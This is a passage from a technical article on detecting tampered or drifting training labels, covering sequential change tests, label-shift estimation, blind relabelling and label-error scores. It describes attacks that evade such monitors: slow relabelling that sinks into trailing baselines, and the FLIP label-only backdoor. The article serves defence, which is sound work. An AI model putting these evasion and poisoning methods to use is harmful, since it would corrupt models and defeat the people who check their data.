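where S_i is the number of labels in class i so far, p_i is its baseline share, B is the multivariate beta function, and the weights α_i determine which alternative shares count most. Setting each α_i in proportion to p_i concentrates the bets on small departures from the baseline. The alarm rule is the same: stop when O_n reaches 1/u.

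These tests take longer to detect a shift after a long quiet period. In the two-outcome example, a normal day with 27 labels multiplies the wealth by about 0.83. After 100 normal days the bettor has almost nothing left, and the same daily loss of three labels would take about 121 days to trigger an alarm. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) measured this effect on an earlier method in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*. The method's median delay grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations.

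Their remedy is to divide the initial wealth among bettors who start at different times. Each bettor holds cash until its start, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a simple division that gives the bettor who starts on day j a share of 1 / (j(j + 1)). Detection then takes about 69 days instead of 121 when the change follows 100 normal days, and about 95 instead of more than 1,000 when it follows 1,000 normal days. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, their version detected late shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods. They also prove that for any test that limits the lifetime risk of a false alarm, the delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change.

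Across 120 series, a Bonferroni correction raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 120 / 0.05 = 2,400. Evidence of the slow attack would take about 44 days to reach that threshold, even if betting began on the attack's first day. A version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-processes divides the threshold by the number of series that pass it together, so six equally affected series would need to reach only 400, which would take about 34 days. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that these rules do not require the series to be independent, which is useful here because the class shares within a source must add up to one.

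The choice between a CUSUM and an e-process depends on how disruptive a false alarm would be. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) recommends controlling the lifetime probability of a false alarm when even one is unacceptable, and the average run length when a team can tolerate an occasional one. The CUSUM seems the better choice for a team that only has to look at some pictures after each alarm, while an e-process makes more sense when an alarm automatically blocks a training run. The paper also cautions that an average run length alone isn't enough. A monitor that raised a false alarm on its first day half the time and otherwise waited 400 days would still average about 200 days.

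### Seasons, new classes and new guidelines

All these methods assume that a label's normal share is constant, but it often varies. Freight traffic falls at weekends, so a monitor with one baseline for the whole week will report missing trucks every Saturday. The team can instead calculate each day's z-score against the same day in earlier weeks and feed the scores into a single CUSUM. This requires a separate baseline for each day of the week, and therefore seven times as much trusted data.

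A monitor that compares two windows of recent data can cancel out a regular cycle if each window covers the full cycle. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, looked for a leak in a water network where demand followed daily and weekly cycles. One-day windows flagged the weekends, while one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. However, a monitor with one-week windows also misses any unwanted change that has become part of the same weekly cycle.

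Comparing sources with each other removes seasonal changes that affect them all equally, without having to model those changes. Suppose each of the 20 sources normally supplies 27 truck labels a day, or 5% of the 540 total. If truck traffic halves everywhere on a Sunday, each source still supplies 5% of the truck labels. If one source loses three labels on a weekday, it supplies 24 of 537, or 4.5%, and the z-score is about −0.56, almost the same as before. Lindon and Malek prove that any effect that multiplies every group's rate equally cancels out. The comparison therefore can't detect an attacker or a bug that removes the same fraction of truck labels from every source.

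New classes cause a different false alarm. If a team adds a "van" class that takes 10% of the labels from each existing class, the truck count falls from 27 to 24.3, which looks almost identical to the slow attack. The team can avoid this by leaving out the new class when it calculates the old classes' shares. If the vans were all previously labelled as trucks, the team should count trucks and vans together until it has a baseline for each. A label that isn't on the approved list should raise an alarm the first time it appears, without a statistical test.

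Before a planned guideline change, annotators can label the same sample under the old and new guides to predict the new label shares. The team can then check whether the real labels shift as predicted. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) develops a sequential test for confirming a shift specified in advance. The test assumes strict label shift, which a new guide violates, but the same idea works on plain label counts. In the earlier forum example, the new guide raises the "abusive" share from 10% to 30%. The test keeps a running score, called wealth, that starts at 1. Each "abusive" label multiplies it by 3 and each "acceptable" label by 0.78, so about 20 posts are enough to pass a threshold of 20.

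That result would confirm that the share has risen, but a share of 35% would pass the test too. The team therefore needs to restart its monitors with the predicted shares as the baseline. Switching off alarms during the changeover instead would give an attacker a convenient time to act.

### Baselines that update themselves

Many teams compare each day's count with recent data, such as the average of the previous seven days, so that they don't have to update the baseline by hand. Slow tampering then becomes part of the baseline. In the 16-day attack, the class's count is three labels below the trailing average on the first day and 2.6 below on the second. By the eighth day, the average has also fallen to 24, so the gap is zero. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.3 gains only about 0.6 on average before the gap becomes too small to raise it further.

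An attacker who knows this can remove more labels by increasing the number removed per day by one each week. After ten weeks, the class has lost more than a third of its labels, but the expected count has never been more than one below the trailing average.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, showed a similar attack on a detector that learned from recent weeks of network traffic to spot unusual activity. They added traffic, increasing the volume by 5% a week for three weeks. A later attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection, compared with 4% without the poisoning.

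These attacks don't always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tried to poison a detector that kept learning from new sensor signals. Larger attacks always set off an alert, either on the poisoned input or on a clean validation sample. The clean sample matters because the attacker couldn't gradually change it.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, also use a fixed reference set. They explain that if a monitor adds new data to its reference set, data from after a change makes later data look normal. They work out exactly how reusing the fixed set affects the test. Their method ranks numerical values, so it applies to labels that are scores but not directly to class names. For scores, they recommend combining a test for movement up or down with one for movement towards the extremes. A test of direction alone can miss tampering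 that moves equal numbers of middling ratings to the top and bottom of a scale.

A fixed baseline has to be large, because a CUSUM also adds up any error in the baseline. A share of 2.7% estimated from 6,720 labels has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. If the estimate is too high by that amount, the sum rises on normal days, and the monitor with a threshold of 5 raises a false alarm about every 28 days instead of every 199. Even with a baseline of 100,000 labels, being off by one standard error cuts the interval to about 104 days.

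Fixed baselines become outdated, so the team has to replace them. A reasonable compromise is to run two monitors, one that compares label counts with recent data to catch sudden faults and one that compares them with a fixed baseline to catch slow changes. The team updates the fixed baseline only after people have checked a sample of the labels behind the change.

### Gradual and abrupt changes

The NSA bases its rule of thumb about speed on the idea that attackers often want to affect a model's performance quickly and significantly, while drift usually begins with small losses of accuracy. The rule concerns a model's performance and inputs, and the agency offers it only as a likelihood.

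The reasoning is weaker for training labels. Someone attacking a live system may need quick results, but flipped labels have no effect until the next training run. If the team retrains once a month, an attacker gains nothing by making all the flips in one night and is more likely to be caught. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists poisoning that builds up gradually to avoid detection as a direction for future attacks. The 2008 attack on the traffic detector had already shown that a gradual approach can be effective.

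Abrupt changes also have many innocent causes. The NSA's example of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, would happen all at once. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) treats abrupt drift as an ordinary type, alongside gradual, incremental and recurring drift. Slides from a 2021 talk published by the computing association USENIX attribute most failures in production machine learning to ordinary software problems, such as badly validated releases, overload and faulty interactions between systems.

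The speed of a change may be only weak evidence of an attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team sees 50 abrupt and 20 gradual innocent changes in a year, along with one attack that has an 80% chance of being abrupt. Ignoring speed, the chance that a given change is the attack is 1 in 71, or 1.4%. For an abrupt change it is 0.8 / 50.8, or 1.6%, and for a gradual one it is 0.2 / 20.2, or 1.0%. The rule is right here that abrupt changes are more likely to be attacks, but a team that dismissed gradual changes would miss one attack in five.

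The speed of a change in label counts helps the team decide where to look first. If the change is abrupt, the team can compare its start time with software releases and the access log. For a gradual change, the team needs to search weeks of writes, perhaps for an account that changes a few labels every day.

### Testing the monitor with planted changes

The run lengths above come from formulas whose assumptions real data may not meet. A team can test its monitor directly by planting changes in a copy of its data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* similarly uses artificial data streams because the point where the drift begins is known in advance.

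The team starts with a few months of trusted labels in their original order, because shuffling the days would remove seasonal patterns and any dependence between consecutive days. It runs the monitor on an unaltered copy and counts the alarms. With 120 series, 100 days and a threshold of 5 for falls, the formula gives about 60 false alarms. If real counts vary one and a half times as much from day to day as the binomial formula gives, there will be closer to 300. The team should then recalculate its z-scores with the measured variation or raise the threshold.

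Next, the team plants changes in fresh copies, for example by changing three random truck labels to car each day for 16 days. It should vary the size, source and starting date of the changes, and include sudden losses, slow losses and equal swaps between two classes. Some changes should begin only after a long normal period, because Liu and colleagues show that a monitor that reacts quickly at first may react much more slowly later. The team should mark the copies clearly and store them separately so that nobody trains a model on them.

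For each planted change, the team records whether the monitor raised an alarm and how many days it took. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) uses the conditional average detection delay, which is the average delay in runs with no false alarm before the change. The team should report missed changes separately, because averaging only the successful detections makes a monitor look faster than it is. The team also needs enough runs to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the monitor catches 60 of 100 planted attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 70%.

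## Telling a change in the world from a change in the labelling

Monitors can show that a label's share has changed, but not why. Suppose a bank reviews suspicious payments, and 10% of the baseline cases are labelled "fraud". In a new batch of 10,000, only 6% are. Fraud may have become rarer, or someone may be labelling fraud as legitimate. Only a real drop in fraud would change the payments themselves, so a team can run a classifier it already trusts on the new batch, estimate how much fraud it contains, and compare that estimate with the labels.

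### Estimating class shares from inputs alone

Suppose the classifier flags 80% of fraud and 5% of legitimate payments. If 10% of payments are fraudulent, it flags 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 12.5% of them. The flagged share isn't the fraud share, but the team can work back from one to the other. If π is the true fraud share and r is the flagged share, then

r = 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π), so π = (r − 0.05) / 0.75

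Only 6% of the cases in the new batch are labelled as fraud. If the classifier flags 12.5% of the batch, the estimated fraud share is still 10%, so the labelling has changed. If it flags 9.5%, the estimate is 6%, which matches the labels, so fraud has become rarer.

Lipton and colleagues developed this method for any number of classes and named it black box shift estimation, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Write p for probabilities in the baseline, q for probabilities in the new batch, y for the true class and ŷ for the predicted one. By the law of total probability,

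q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j q(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

The prediction depends only on the input. If examples within each class look the same as before, the classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rates, so q(ŷ = i | y = j) equals p(ŷ = i | y = j). The team can measure those rates on baseline data and arrange them in a confusion matrix C, with one column per true class. Then

q_pred = C q_true, so q_true = C⁻¹ q_pred

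In the fraud example, the columns of C are (0.80, 0.20) for fraud and (0.05, 0.95) for legitimate payments. The top row of C's inverse is (0.95, −0.05) / 0.75. Multiplying it by the predicted shares gives a fraud share of (0.95 × 0.125 − 0.05 × 0.875) / 0.75 = 0.10, as before.

The method requires strict label shift, meaning that p(x | y) stays fixed. Every class in the new batch must also appear in the baseline, and the matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this means that the classifier must flag them at different rates. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. To check suspect labels, the team must also have trained the classifier before the suspect data arrived and measured the matrix on trusted examples held out from training.

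The standard error of the estimate is √(r(1 − r) / n) / 0.75. For 10,000 payments, it is 0.44 percentage points when the classifier flags 12.5% and 0.39 when it flags 9.5%. Error in the matrix adds to this. If the team measured the two rates on 1,000 frauds and 9,000 legitimate payments, the standard error at a 12.5% flag rate rises to about 0.55 points. The gap between 10% and 6% is still more than seven standard errors, but the test would often miss an attacker who relabelled fewer than about 160 of the 1,000 frauds.

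### Adding the new labels back in

The team can also calculate the flagged share separately for payments labelled "fraud" and payments labelled "legitimate". If the labels are right and p(x | y) is fixed, these shares stay near 80% and 5% however common fraud becomes. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 payments, assuming the payments with altered labels were chosen at random.

| What happened | Flagged, all payments | Estimated fraud | Fraud labels | Flagged among "fraud" | Flagged among "legitimate" |
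|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud fell to 6% | 9.5% | 6% | 6% | 80% | 5% |
| Fraud stayed at 10%; 400 frauds relabelled | 12.5% | 10% | 6% | 80% | 8.2% |
| Fraud fell to 8%; 200 frauds relabelled | 11% | 8% | 6% | 80% | 6.6% |
| Fraud stayed at 10%; 300 labels swapped each way | 12.5% | 10% | 10% | 57.5% | 7.5% |

Equal swaps don't change the label counts or the estimated shares, but they are obvious in the last two columns. A team that has the new labels should therefore calculate these rates as well as the overall estimate.

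In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) use the same property to monitor models. They track recall (the share of true frauds that a model flags) and specificity (the share of legitimate payments that it passes), because neither depends on how common fraud is. On synthetic data and four real datasets, their detector raised no excess false alarms under label shift, while detectors based on the overall error rate did. They trust the labels and test whether the model has deteriorated, but the same arithmetic applies here, where the model is fixed and the labels are in doubt.

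Their paper also describes an innocent reason for missing fraud labels. A bank may confirm a fraud only weeks after the payment, when a customer disputes the charge. If the system labels every payment legitimate until fraud is confirmed, a recent batch will look just like the second row of the table. The team can avoid this by comparing batches at the same age, for example by using the labels each batch had 60 days after the payments.

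### The original experiments

Lipton and colleagues first tested whether the classifier's predictions could reveal a shift. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into three equal sets, trained a small neural network on one of them, and varied how many of the fives they removed from the training and validation data. When they removed none, a test on the network's predictions raised false alarms at its nominal rate. When they removed half, it detected the shift more often than a test on the images themselves, and almost as often as a test that used the true labels.

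They then changed the shares of all ten digits at random and estimated the new shares. As the amount of data grew, the estimates improved faster than those from the leading alternative, a kernel method that compares the images directly. The kernel method also became impractical beyond about 8,000 images. The conditions were favourable because the simulation changed only the class shares.

Rabanser and colleagues tested a wider range of changes, including noise, rotations and adversarial changes to images as well as the missing-class trials described earlier. They also compared several ways of summarising the images before testing for a difference. With 1,000 new images, a test on the classifier's probabilities for each class detected 70% of the simulated shifts. A test on raw pixels detected 54%, a model trained to distinguish old images from new ones 51%, and a test on the predicted classes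 alone 46%. Keeping the probabilities therefore seems well worth the extra storage.

The study's results are more encouraging for detecting a change than for finding its cause. When the researchers moderately rotated, moved and zoomed images without changing the class shares, the best detector noticed in 90% of trials with 1,000 images, compared with 40% when examples of one class were missing. Because altered images can also change the classifier's output, such a change is weak evidence that class shares have changed. The detector also found that the official training and test sets of handwritten digits differ, although the split is supposed to be random, with the sixes in the training set leaning slightly further to the right.

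Rabanser and colleagues also say they don't offer the method as a defence against a worst-case attacker. Someone who can alter the inputs as well as the labels could try to keep the classifier's output unchanged.

### What later work adds

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the probability-based test was still very effective with a stronger model on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. But the test is slow because it compares every new window of data with the whole baseline. Their alternative, which checks how often the model's confidence exceeds thresholds set in advance, performed as well or better with about 100,000 times less computation. It detects a change without estimating class shares, so a team can use it to decide when to run the fraud calculation, but not as a replacement for that calculation.

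*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the estimate to online label shift, where data arrives continuously. The method repeats the matrix calculation on each small unlabelled batch and uses the result to update the model. Estimates from small batches are noisy and can be negative. If the classifier flags 4 of 100 payments, the estimated fraud share is (0.04 − 0.05) / 0.75, or −1.3%. Bai and colleagues keep the negative values because the estimates are then right on average. A team that averages daily estimates should do the same, since replacing negative values with zero would make fraud look more common than it is.

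The matrix method is no longer the most accurate way to estimate class shares. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) compares it with two methods that use the classifier's probabilities. Expectation-maximisation starts with a guess at the class shares, adjusts every prediction to fit them, averages the predictions to get new shares, and repeats. LEIP, the method the paper introduces, starts with the most confident predictions and updates the shares one example at a time. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, of the estimated ratio of new to old class shares on CIFAR-10, with a moderate shift and 2,500 validation images. Calibration adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right.

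| Method | Without calibration | With bias-corrected calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the predictions | 9.23 | – |
| Confusion matrix (regularised version) | 2.55 | 1.47 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 3.37 | 1.23 |
| LEIP | 2.83 | 0.57 |

The confusion matrix was the best choice for an uncalibrated classifier, and LEIP was clearly better after good calibration. However, correcting the counts can make them less accurate, evidently because a matrix estimated from too little data can add more error than it removes. With a mild shift and only 1,000 validation images, simply counting predictions had an error of 1.41, lower than any of the corrected methods. Most of this research also uses small, balanced datasets. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) criticises earlier work for rarely considering the large or imbalanced training data that a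 fraud team would have.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, calculate a confidence interval for every entry in the matrix and every predicted share, then use linear programming to find the range of class shares consistent with all of them. With two classes, the team can easily calculate this range by hand. To get 95% confidence overall, it needs about 98.3% confidence for each of the three rates. With the sample sizes above, the classifier flags between 77.0% and 83.0% of fraud, between 4.5% and 5.6% of legitimate payments, and between 11.7% and 13.3% of the new batch. The lowest consistent fraud share is (0.117 − 0.056) / (0.830 − 0.056), or about 8%, and the highest is about 12%. The labelled share of 6% is well below this range.

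Another approach uses the new labels from the start. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) divides the difference between two labelled datasets into parts due to the inputs and the labelling. On CIFAR-10H, a version of CIFAR-10 images with labels from many people, the method detected corruption of 10% of the labels at 3.3 standard deviations, but differences between real groups of annotators were too small to detect. Noisy labels make such measurements harder. In simulations for *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), where the true labelling change was 1.0, the estimate was too high by 0.04 at a label noise level of 0.1 and by 0.49 at a noise level of 1.0.

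### How the estimate can be wrong

The assumption most likely to fail is that examples within a class still look the same. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) describes this as plausible for estimating how common a disease is, but less plausible for estimating opinions when the training data comes from a different part of the population. Fraud is a difficult case because fraudsters change their methods.

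Suppose that 10% of payments are still fraudulent, but half of the fraud is a new kind that the classifier flags only 20% of the time. The classifier then flags 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 9.5% of payments, so the estimated fraud share is 6%. If the reviewers correctly label 10% as fraud, they appear to have labelled 400 legitimate payments as fraud. If they also miss most of the new fraud and label only 6%, the labels match the estimate and both are wrong. Calculating the flag rate separately for each label doesn't help either. When the reviewers are right, the classifier flags 50% of the payments labelled "fraud" and 5% of those labelled "legitimate", exactly as it would if they had mislabelled 400 random legitimate payments, so someone has to look at the payments to tell these cases apart.

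More data doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues simulated five classes and then increased the variance within each class by 20%. They used the estimated class shares and their confidence ranges to produce sets of candidate classes that should have included the true class 90% of the time. The sets did so 91% of the time with 500 examples but only 87.5% with 100,000, because the wider ranges at small sample sizes had partly hidden the error.

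A software fault can also change how a class looks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. A failed database join can fill their activity counts with zeros, which looks like a real fall in listening. A standard method for estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, had an average error of 0.01 when customers' behaviour had changed and 0.16 after a failed join. A similar fault could affect the fraud classifier, so the team should check for failed joins and missing values before attributing a change to the labels.

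The check also fails if the classifier learned from tampered labels. Suppose an attacker relabels one kind of fraud, which accounts for 4 of the 10 percentage points of fraud, as legitimate in both the training data and the new batch. The classifier learns to treat it as legitimate and flags only 5% of it. It flags 9.5% of the new payments overall, which gives an estimated fraud share of 6%, the same as the labelled share. A confusion matrix measured on data with the same tampering would look normal too. Lipton and colleagues suggest using a classifier that is already deployed, mainly because this saves data. Such a classifier also helps here if its training data predates the attack.

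When the classifier often confuses two classes, the matrix is close to having no inverse and the estimate becomes imprecise. If a classifier predicts "truck" for 55% of trucks and 45% of vans, the estimate divides by 0.10 instead of 0.75. With 10,000 vehicles, half of them trucks, the estimated share of trucks has a standard error of 5 percentage points. For larger matrices, the error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove grows as the smallest singular value shrinks, and this value is zero when the matrix has no inverse. They recommend choosing the classifier for which it is largest. They also suggest merging classes that the classifier can't separate, but if trucks and vans are merged, the team can't detect trucks relabelled as vans.

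The share of a rare class is hard to estimate, even with a good classifier. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a batch of 10,000 has about 10 frauds. If the classifier flags 8 of them, along with 500 legitimate payments, the standard error of the estimated fraud share is 0.29 percentage points. That is almost three times the share itself, so the team could lose every fraud label and be unable to tell from the estimate. If a class was rare in the baseline, the team also has few examples from which to measure its column of the matrix. In the driving images used by Li and colleagues, trailers were 0.15% of the objects in Singapore (139 examples) but 3.8% in Boston.

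### Relabelling a blind sample

A simpler check, which needs no classifier, is to have trusted people relabel a random sample of the new batch without seeing the existing labels. This works for new subtypes too, as long as people can recognise them.

If a share d of the labels is wrong, a sample of ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d) examples, or roughly 3 / d, has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. That means checking 74 payments if 4% of the labels are wrong, about 300 if 1% are, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. Finding one of the 48 altered truck labels in the earlier example would take about 400 clips.

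One disagreement is weak evidence, though, because honest labellers also disagree. Suppose they normally disagree on 1% of payments, and relabelling 400 frauds raises this to 5%. With a sample of 120 payments and an alarm at four or more disagreements, the false-alarm rate is about 3% and the chance of detecting the change is about 86%. Comparing the two labels for each payment needs far fewer payments than estimating the fraud share again, which would take about 320 to distinguish 10% from 6% with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

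If the team has a classifier, it can also sample from the flagged payments that are labelled "legitimate". The second row of the earlier table has 770 of these, and 320 are frauds, so a sample of 20 would include about eight frauds. The random sample is still necessary because the other 80 relabelled frauds are among the payments the classifier didn't flag.

The people who relabel can also make mistakes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined CIFAR-10H annotators who each labelled 200 images in one session. It identified 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half to the second. Some annotators whose accuracy declined gradually still passed the attention checks. Such fatigue can innocently change how the original data is labelled, and it could also produce false disagreements in the check.

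To guard against fatigue, the team can keep relabelling sessions short and mix in an equal number of baseline payments in random order, without revealing which are which. Tired relabellers will disagree with both sets of labels, while a change in the original labelling will produce more disagreements in the new batch. The relabellers also need the same annotation guide and information as the original reviewers. If the original reviewers could see customers' later disputes and the relabellers can't, many of the disagreements will come from that difference rather than from tampering.

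## Finding individual wrong labels

Class totals don't change when someone relabels 500 dogs as cats and 500 cats as dogs. A blind sample can show that some labels are wrong, but using this method to find all 1,000 in a dataset of 50,000 would mean relabelling nearly everything. It takes less work to have software score how badly each label fits its example and have people check only the examples with the worst scores.

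### Three ways to score a label

Neighbour and prototype scores compare images by their feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a neural network called an encoder computes from them. Similar images should have similar vectors. If every vector is scaled to length one, the dot product ⟨f_i, f_j⟩ of the vectors for images i and j measures how similar the images are, and it equals 1 when the vectors are identical.

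The neighbour score is the share of an image's k most similar images that have a different label:

d(i) = (1/k) Σ 1[y_j ≠ y_i]

The sum runs over the k neighbours, and 1[…] equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image of a dog has 20 nearest neighbours, of which 17 have the label "dog", two "cat" and one "deer". If the image's own label is "dog", it scores 3/20, or 0.15. If someone has changed it to "cat", it scores 18/20, or 0.90. A simple rule is to flag anything above 0.5. The score works less well when many flipped images are similar to each other, because they are then neighbours with matching labels.

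The prototype score compares an image with the average features of each class. If μ_c is that average for class c, rescaled to length one, then

p(i) = max_c ⟨f_i, μ_c⟩ − ⟨f_i, μ_(y_i)⟩

Suppose an image is closest to the dog prototype, with a similarity of 0.70, and has a similarity of 0.55 to the cat prototype. It scores 0.15 if its label is "cat" and 0 if its label is "dog". Flipped labels also distort the prototypes. In the FLIP attack that turns dogs into cats, the flips make up nearly a quarter of the "cat" labels. Dey and Islam therefore dropped the 20% of each class farthest from its prototype and recalculated the prototype. From the "cat" class, that removes 1,300 images, so at best about 200 of the 1,500 flipped ones still affect the prototype.

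Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed into a general method, uses a classifier's predicted probabilities. The classifier must not have trained on the example it is judging, so the team splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. Each class j gets its own threshold, the average probability that the model gives to class j for examples already labelled j:

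t_j = average of p_j(x) over examples x labelled j

In an example adapted from Northcutt and colleagues, the threshold is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. The model gives a photograph labelled "fox" a 0.9 probability of being a dog and a 0.08 probability of being a fox. Only the dog probability passes its threshold, so the photograph counts as a likely dog. Separate thresholds help when a model is generally more confident about some classes than others.

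The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose that of 100 photographs labelled "fox", 60 count as foxes, 15 count as dogs and 25 pass no threshold. The estimated number of dogs is 100 × 15 / (60 + 15) = 20. The team can then check the 20 photographs whose dog probability exceeds their fox probability by the most.

This method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so every dog is equally likely to be mislabelled. That is a fair approximation for some honest mistakes, but an attacker can choose which dogs to mislabel.

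### How well the scores find honest mistakes

Researchers often summarise how well such scores work by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Randomly flipped labels are easier to find than human mistakes. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, let each method flag exactly as many labels as were wrong, then counted the wrong labels it missed. When they flipped 20% of CIFAR-10 labels at random, the best method missed 7% of the wrong labels, and four versions of confident learning missed between 9% and 24%. On CIFAR-10N, which has labels from real annotators, 9% of the combined labels were wrong. The best method missed 23% of these, and confident learning missed between 30% and 52%. This is probably because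 people mislabel images that are also hard for a model.

Pickler and colleagues recommend comparing the probability of the given label with that of the most probable other label, after averaging both over all passes through the training data. This needs only one training run because networks tend to learn the general pattern before they memorise wrong labels. No method was best on every dataset. Newer scores also detect human errors less well than random flips. The one in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.995 on random flips and 0.958 on the combined CIFAR-10N labels. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) looks for outliers among a network's features and finds a larger share of errors than confident learning does.

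Honest mistakes are common even in well-known datasets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that 11.1% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. The other 39% were difficult images with correct labels, so a team that automatically deleted every image its models got wrong would lose these too.

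### A backdoor made only of labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presents FLIP, an attack designed with malicious crowd workers in mind. It plants a backdoor in a model by changing only the training labels. The attacker first trains models on an ordinary backdoored dataset, in which some images carry the trigger. The victim never receives these altered images. Instead, the attacker uses optimisation to choose false labels for the clean images, so that training on them changes a new model in a similar way.

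The choice of images matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, 1,000 flips chosen this way gave an attack success rate of 99.4%, while 1,000 flips on randomly chosen images gave 16%. With fewer flips, the success rate was 12% for 150, 55% for 300 and 87% for 500.

Dey and Islam's October 2026 study tests which label checks can stop a label-flipping attack. They flipped 1,500 labels in each of four versions of the attack: truck-to-deer, dog-to-cat, cat-to-dog and car-to-truck. In truck-to-deer, for example, the attacker wants the model to classify trucks as deer. The defender has no trusted data and doesn't know whether an attack has taken place.

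They don't consider counting the images in each class, which would reveal the truck-to-deer version as clearly as the dog-to-cat one. In the truck-to-deer version, 1,209 flipped images are labeled "deer" and 1,297 are trucks that have lost their label, so the number of images labeled "deer" rises from 5,000 to about 6,200 and the number labeled "truck" falls to about 3,700.

Even a team that knew only that deer should make up about 10% of new data could detect the extra deer by counting. The expected count has a standard deviation of √(50,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 67, and the extra deer are 18 times that. A 300-flip attack with the same mix of labels would add about 242 deer, or 3.6 standard deviations, while 150 flips would add 1.8 standard deviations and probably pass unnoticed. Counting doesn't work if nobody knows how many deer to expect, as with a new collection of pictures from the web.

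### Which features to use

Most earlier filters look for poisoned examples in the features of a model trained on the suspect data. But that model has learned to fit the suspect labels, so it may already group dog images labeled as cats with the real cats. To measure this effect, Dey and Islam changed only the features and kept the labels, score and performance measure the same.

On the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.546 with features from the poisoned model, barely better than chance. It reached 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image encoder that was trained without the labels. Training on the flipped labels caused the poisoned model's poor result, since the same small classifier's features gave 0.995 when Dey and Islam trained it on the correct labels as a control. A real defender couldn't run this control because it requires the correct labels.

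The table shows a stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It is roughly the average share of flagged labels that were really flipped, as the team flags more labels. Flagging at random would give 0.03.

| Source of features | Neighbour score, truck-to-deer | Neighbour score, dog-to-cat | Trimmed prototype, truck-to-deer | Trimmed prototype, dog-to-cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
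| Model trained on poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Model trained on correct labels (control) | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Deep k-NN is a filter that flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE* that it has no advantage when an attacker manipulates the labels themselves. Given the result above, this seems true when the filter uses the poisoned model's features, but not when it uses independent ones.

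Independent features don't help every filter, though. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and looks for a suspicious minority, without comparing images with their labels. Among the images labelled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned model's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's. It relies on structure that the poisoned model creates as it learns the backdoor, which DINOv2 has not learned.

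### Deleting suspects and retraining

Dey and Islam then deleted the most suspicious images and retrained the classifier. To decide how many to delete, they counted the images whose neighbours mostly had a different label. They chose that many images by trimmed prototype score, using the small DINOv2 encoder.

They compared this with SPECTRE, the filter that Jha and colleagues recommend against FLIP. SPECTRE estimates how the poisoned model's features normally vary within a class, using statistics that a minority of bad images can't easily distort, and removes the images that differ most from that pattern. In Jha and colleagues' test with 1,500 flipped labels, SPECTRE cut the attack's success rate to 1.7%, while two simpler filters left it at 79% and 86%.

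| Attack | Filter | Images deleted | Accuracy on normal images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-to-deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck-to-deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck-to-deer | Trimmed prototype | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog-to-cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog-to-cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog-to-cat | Trimmed prototype | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

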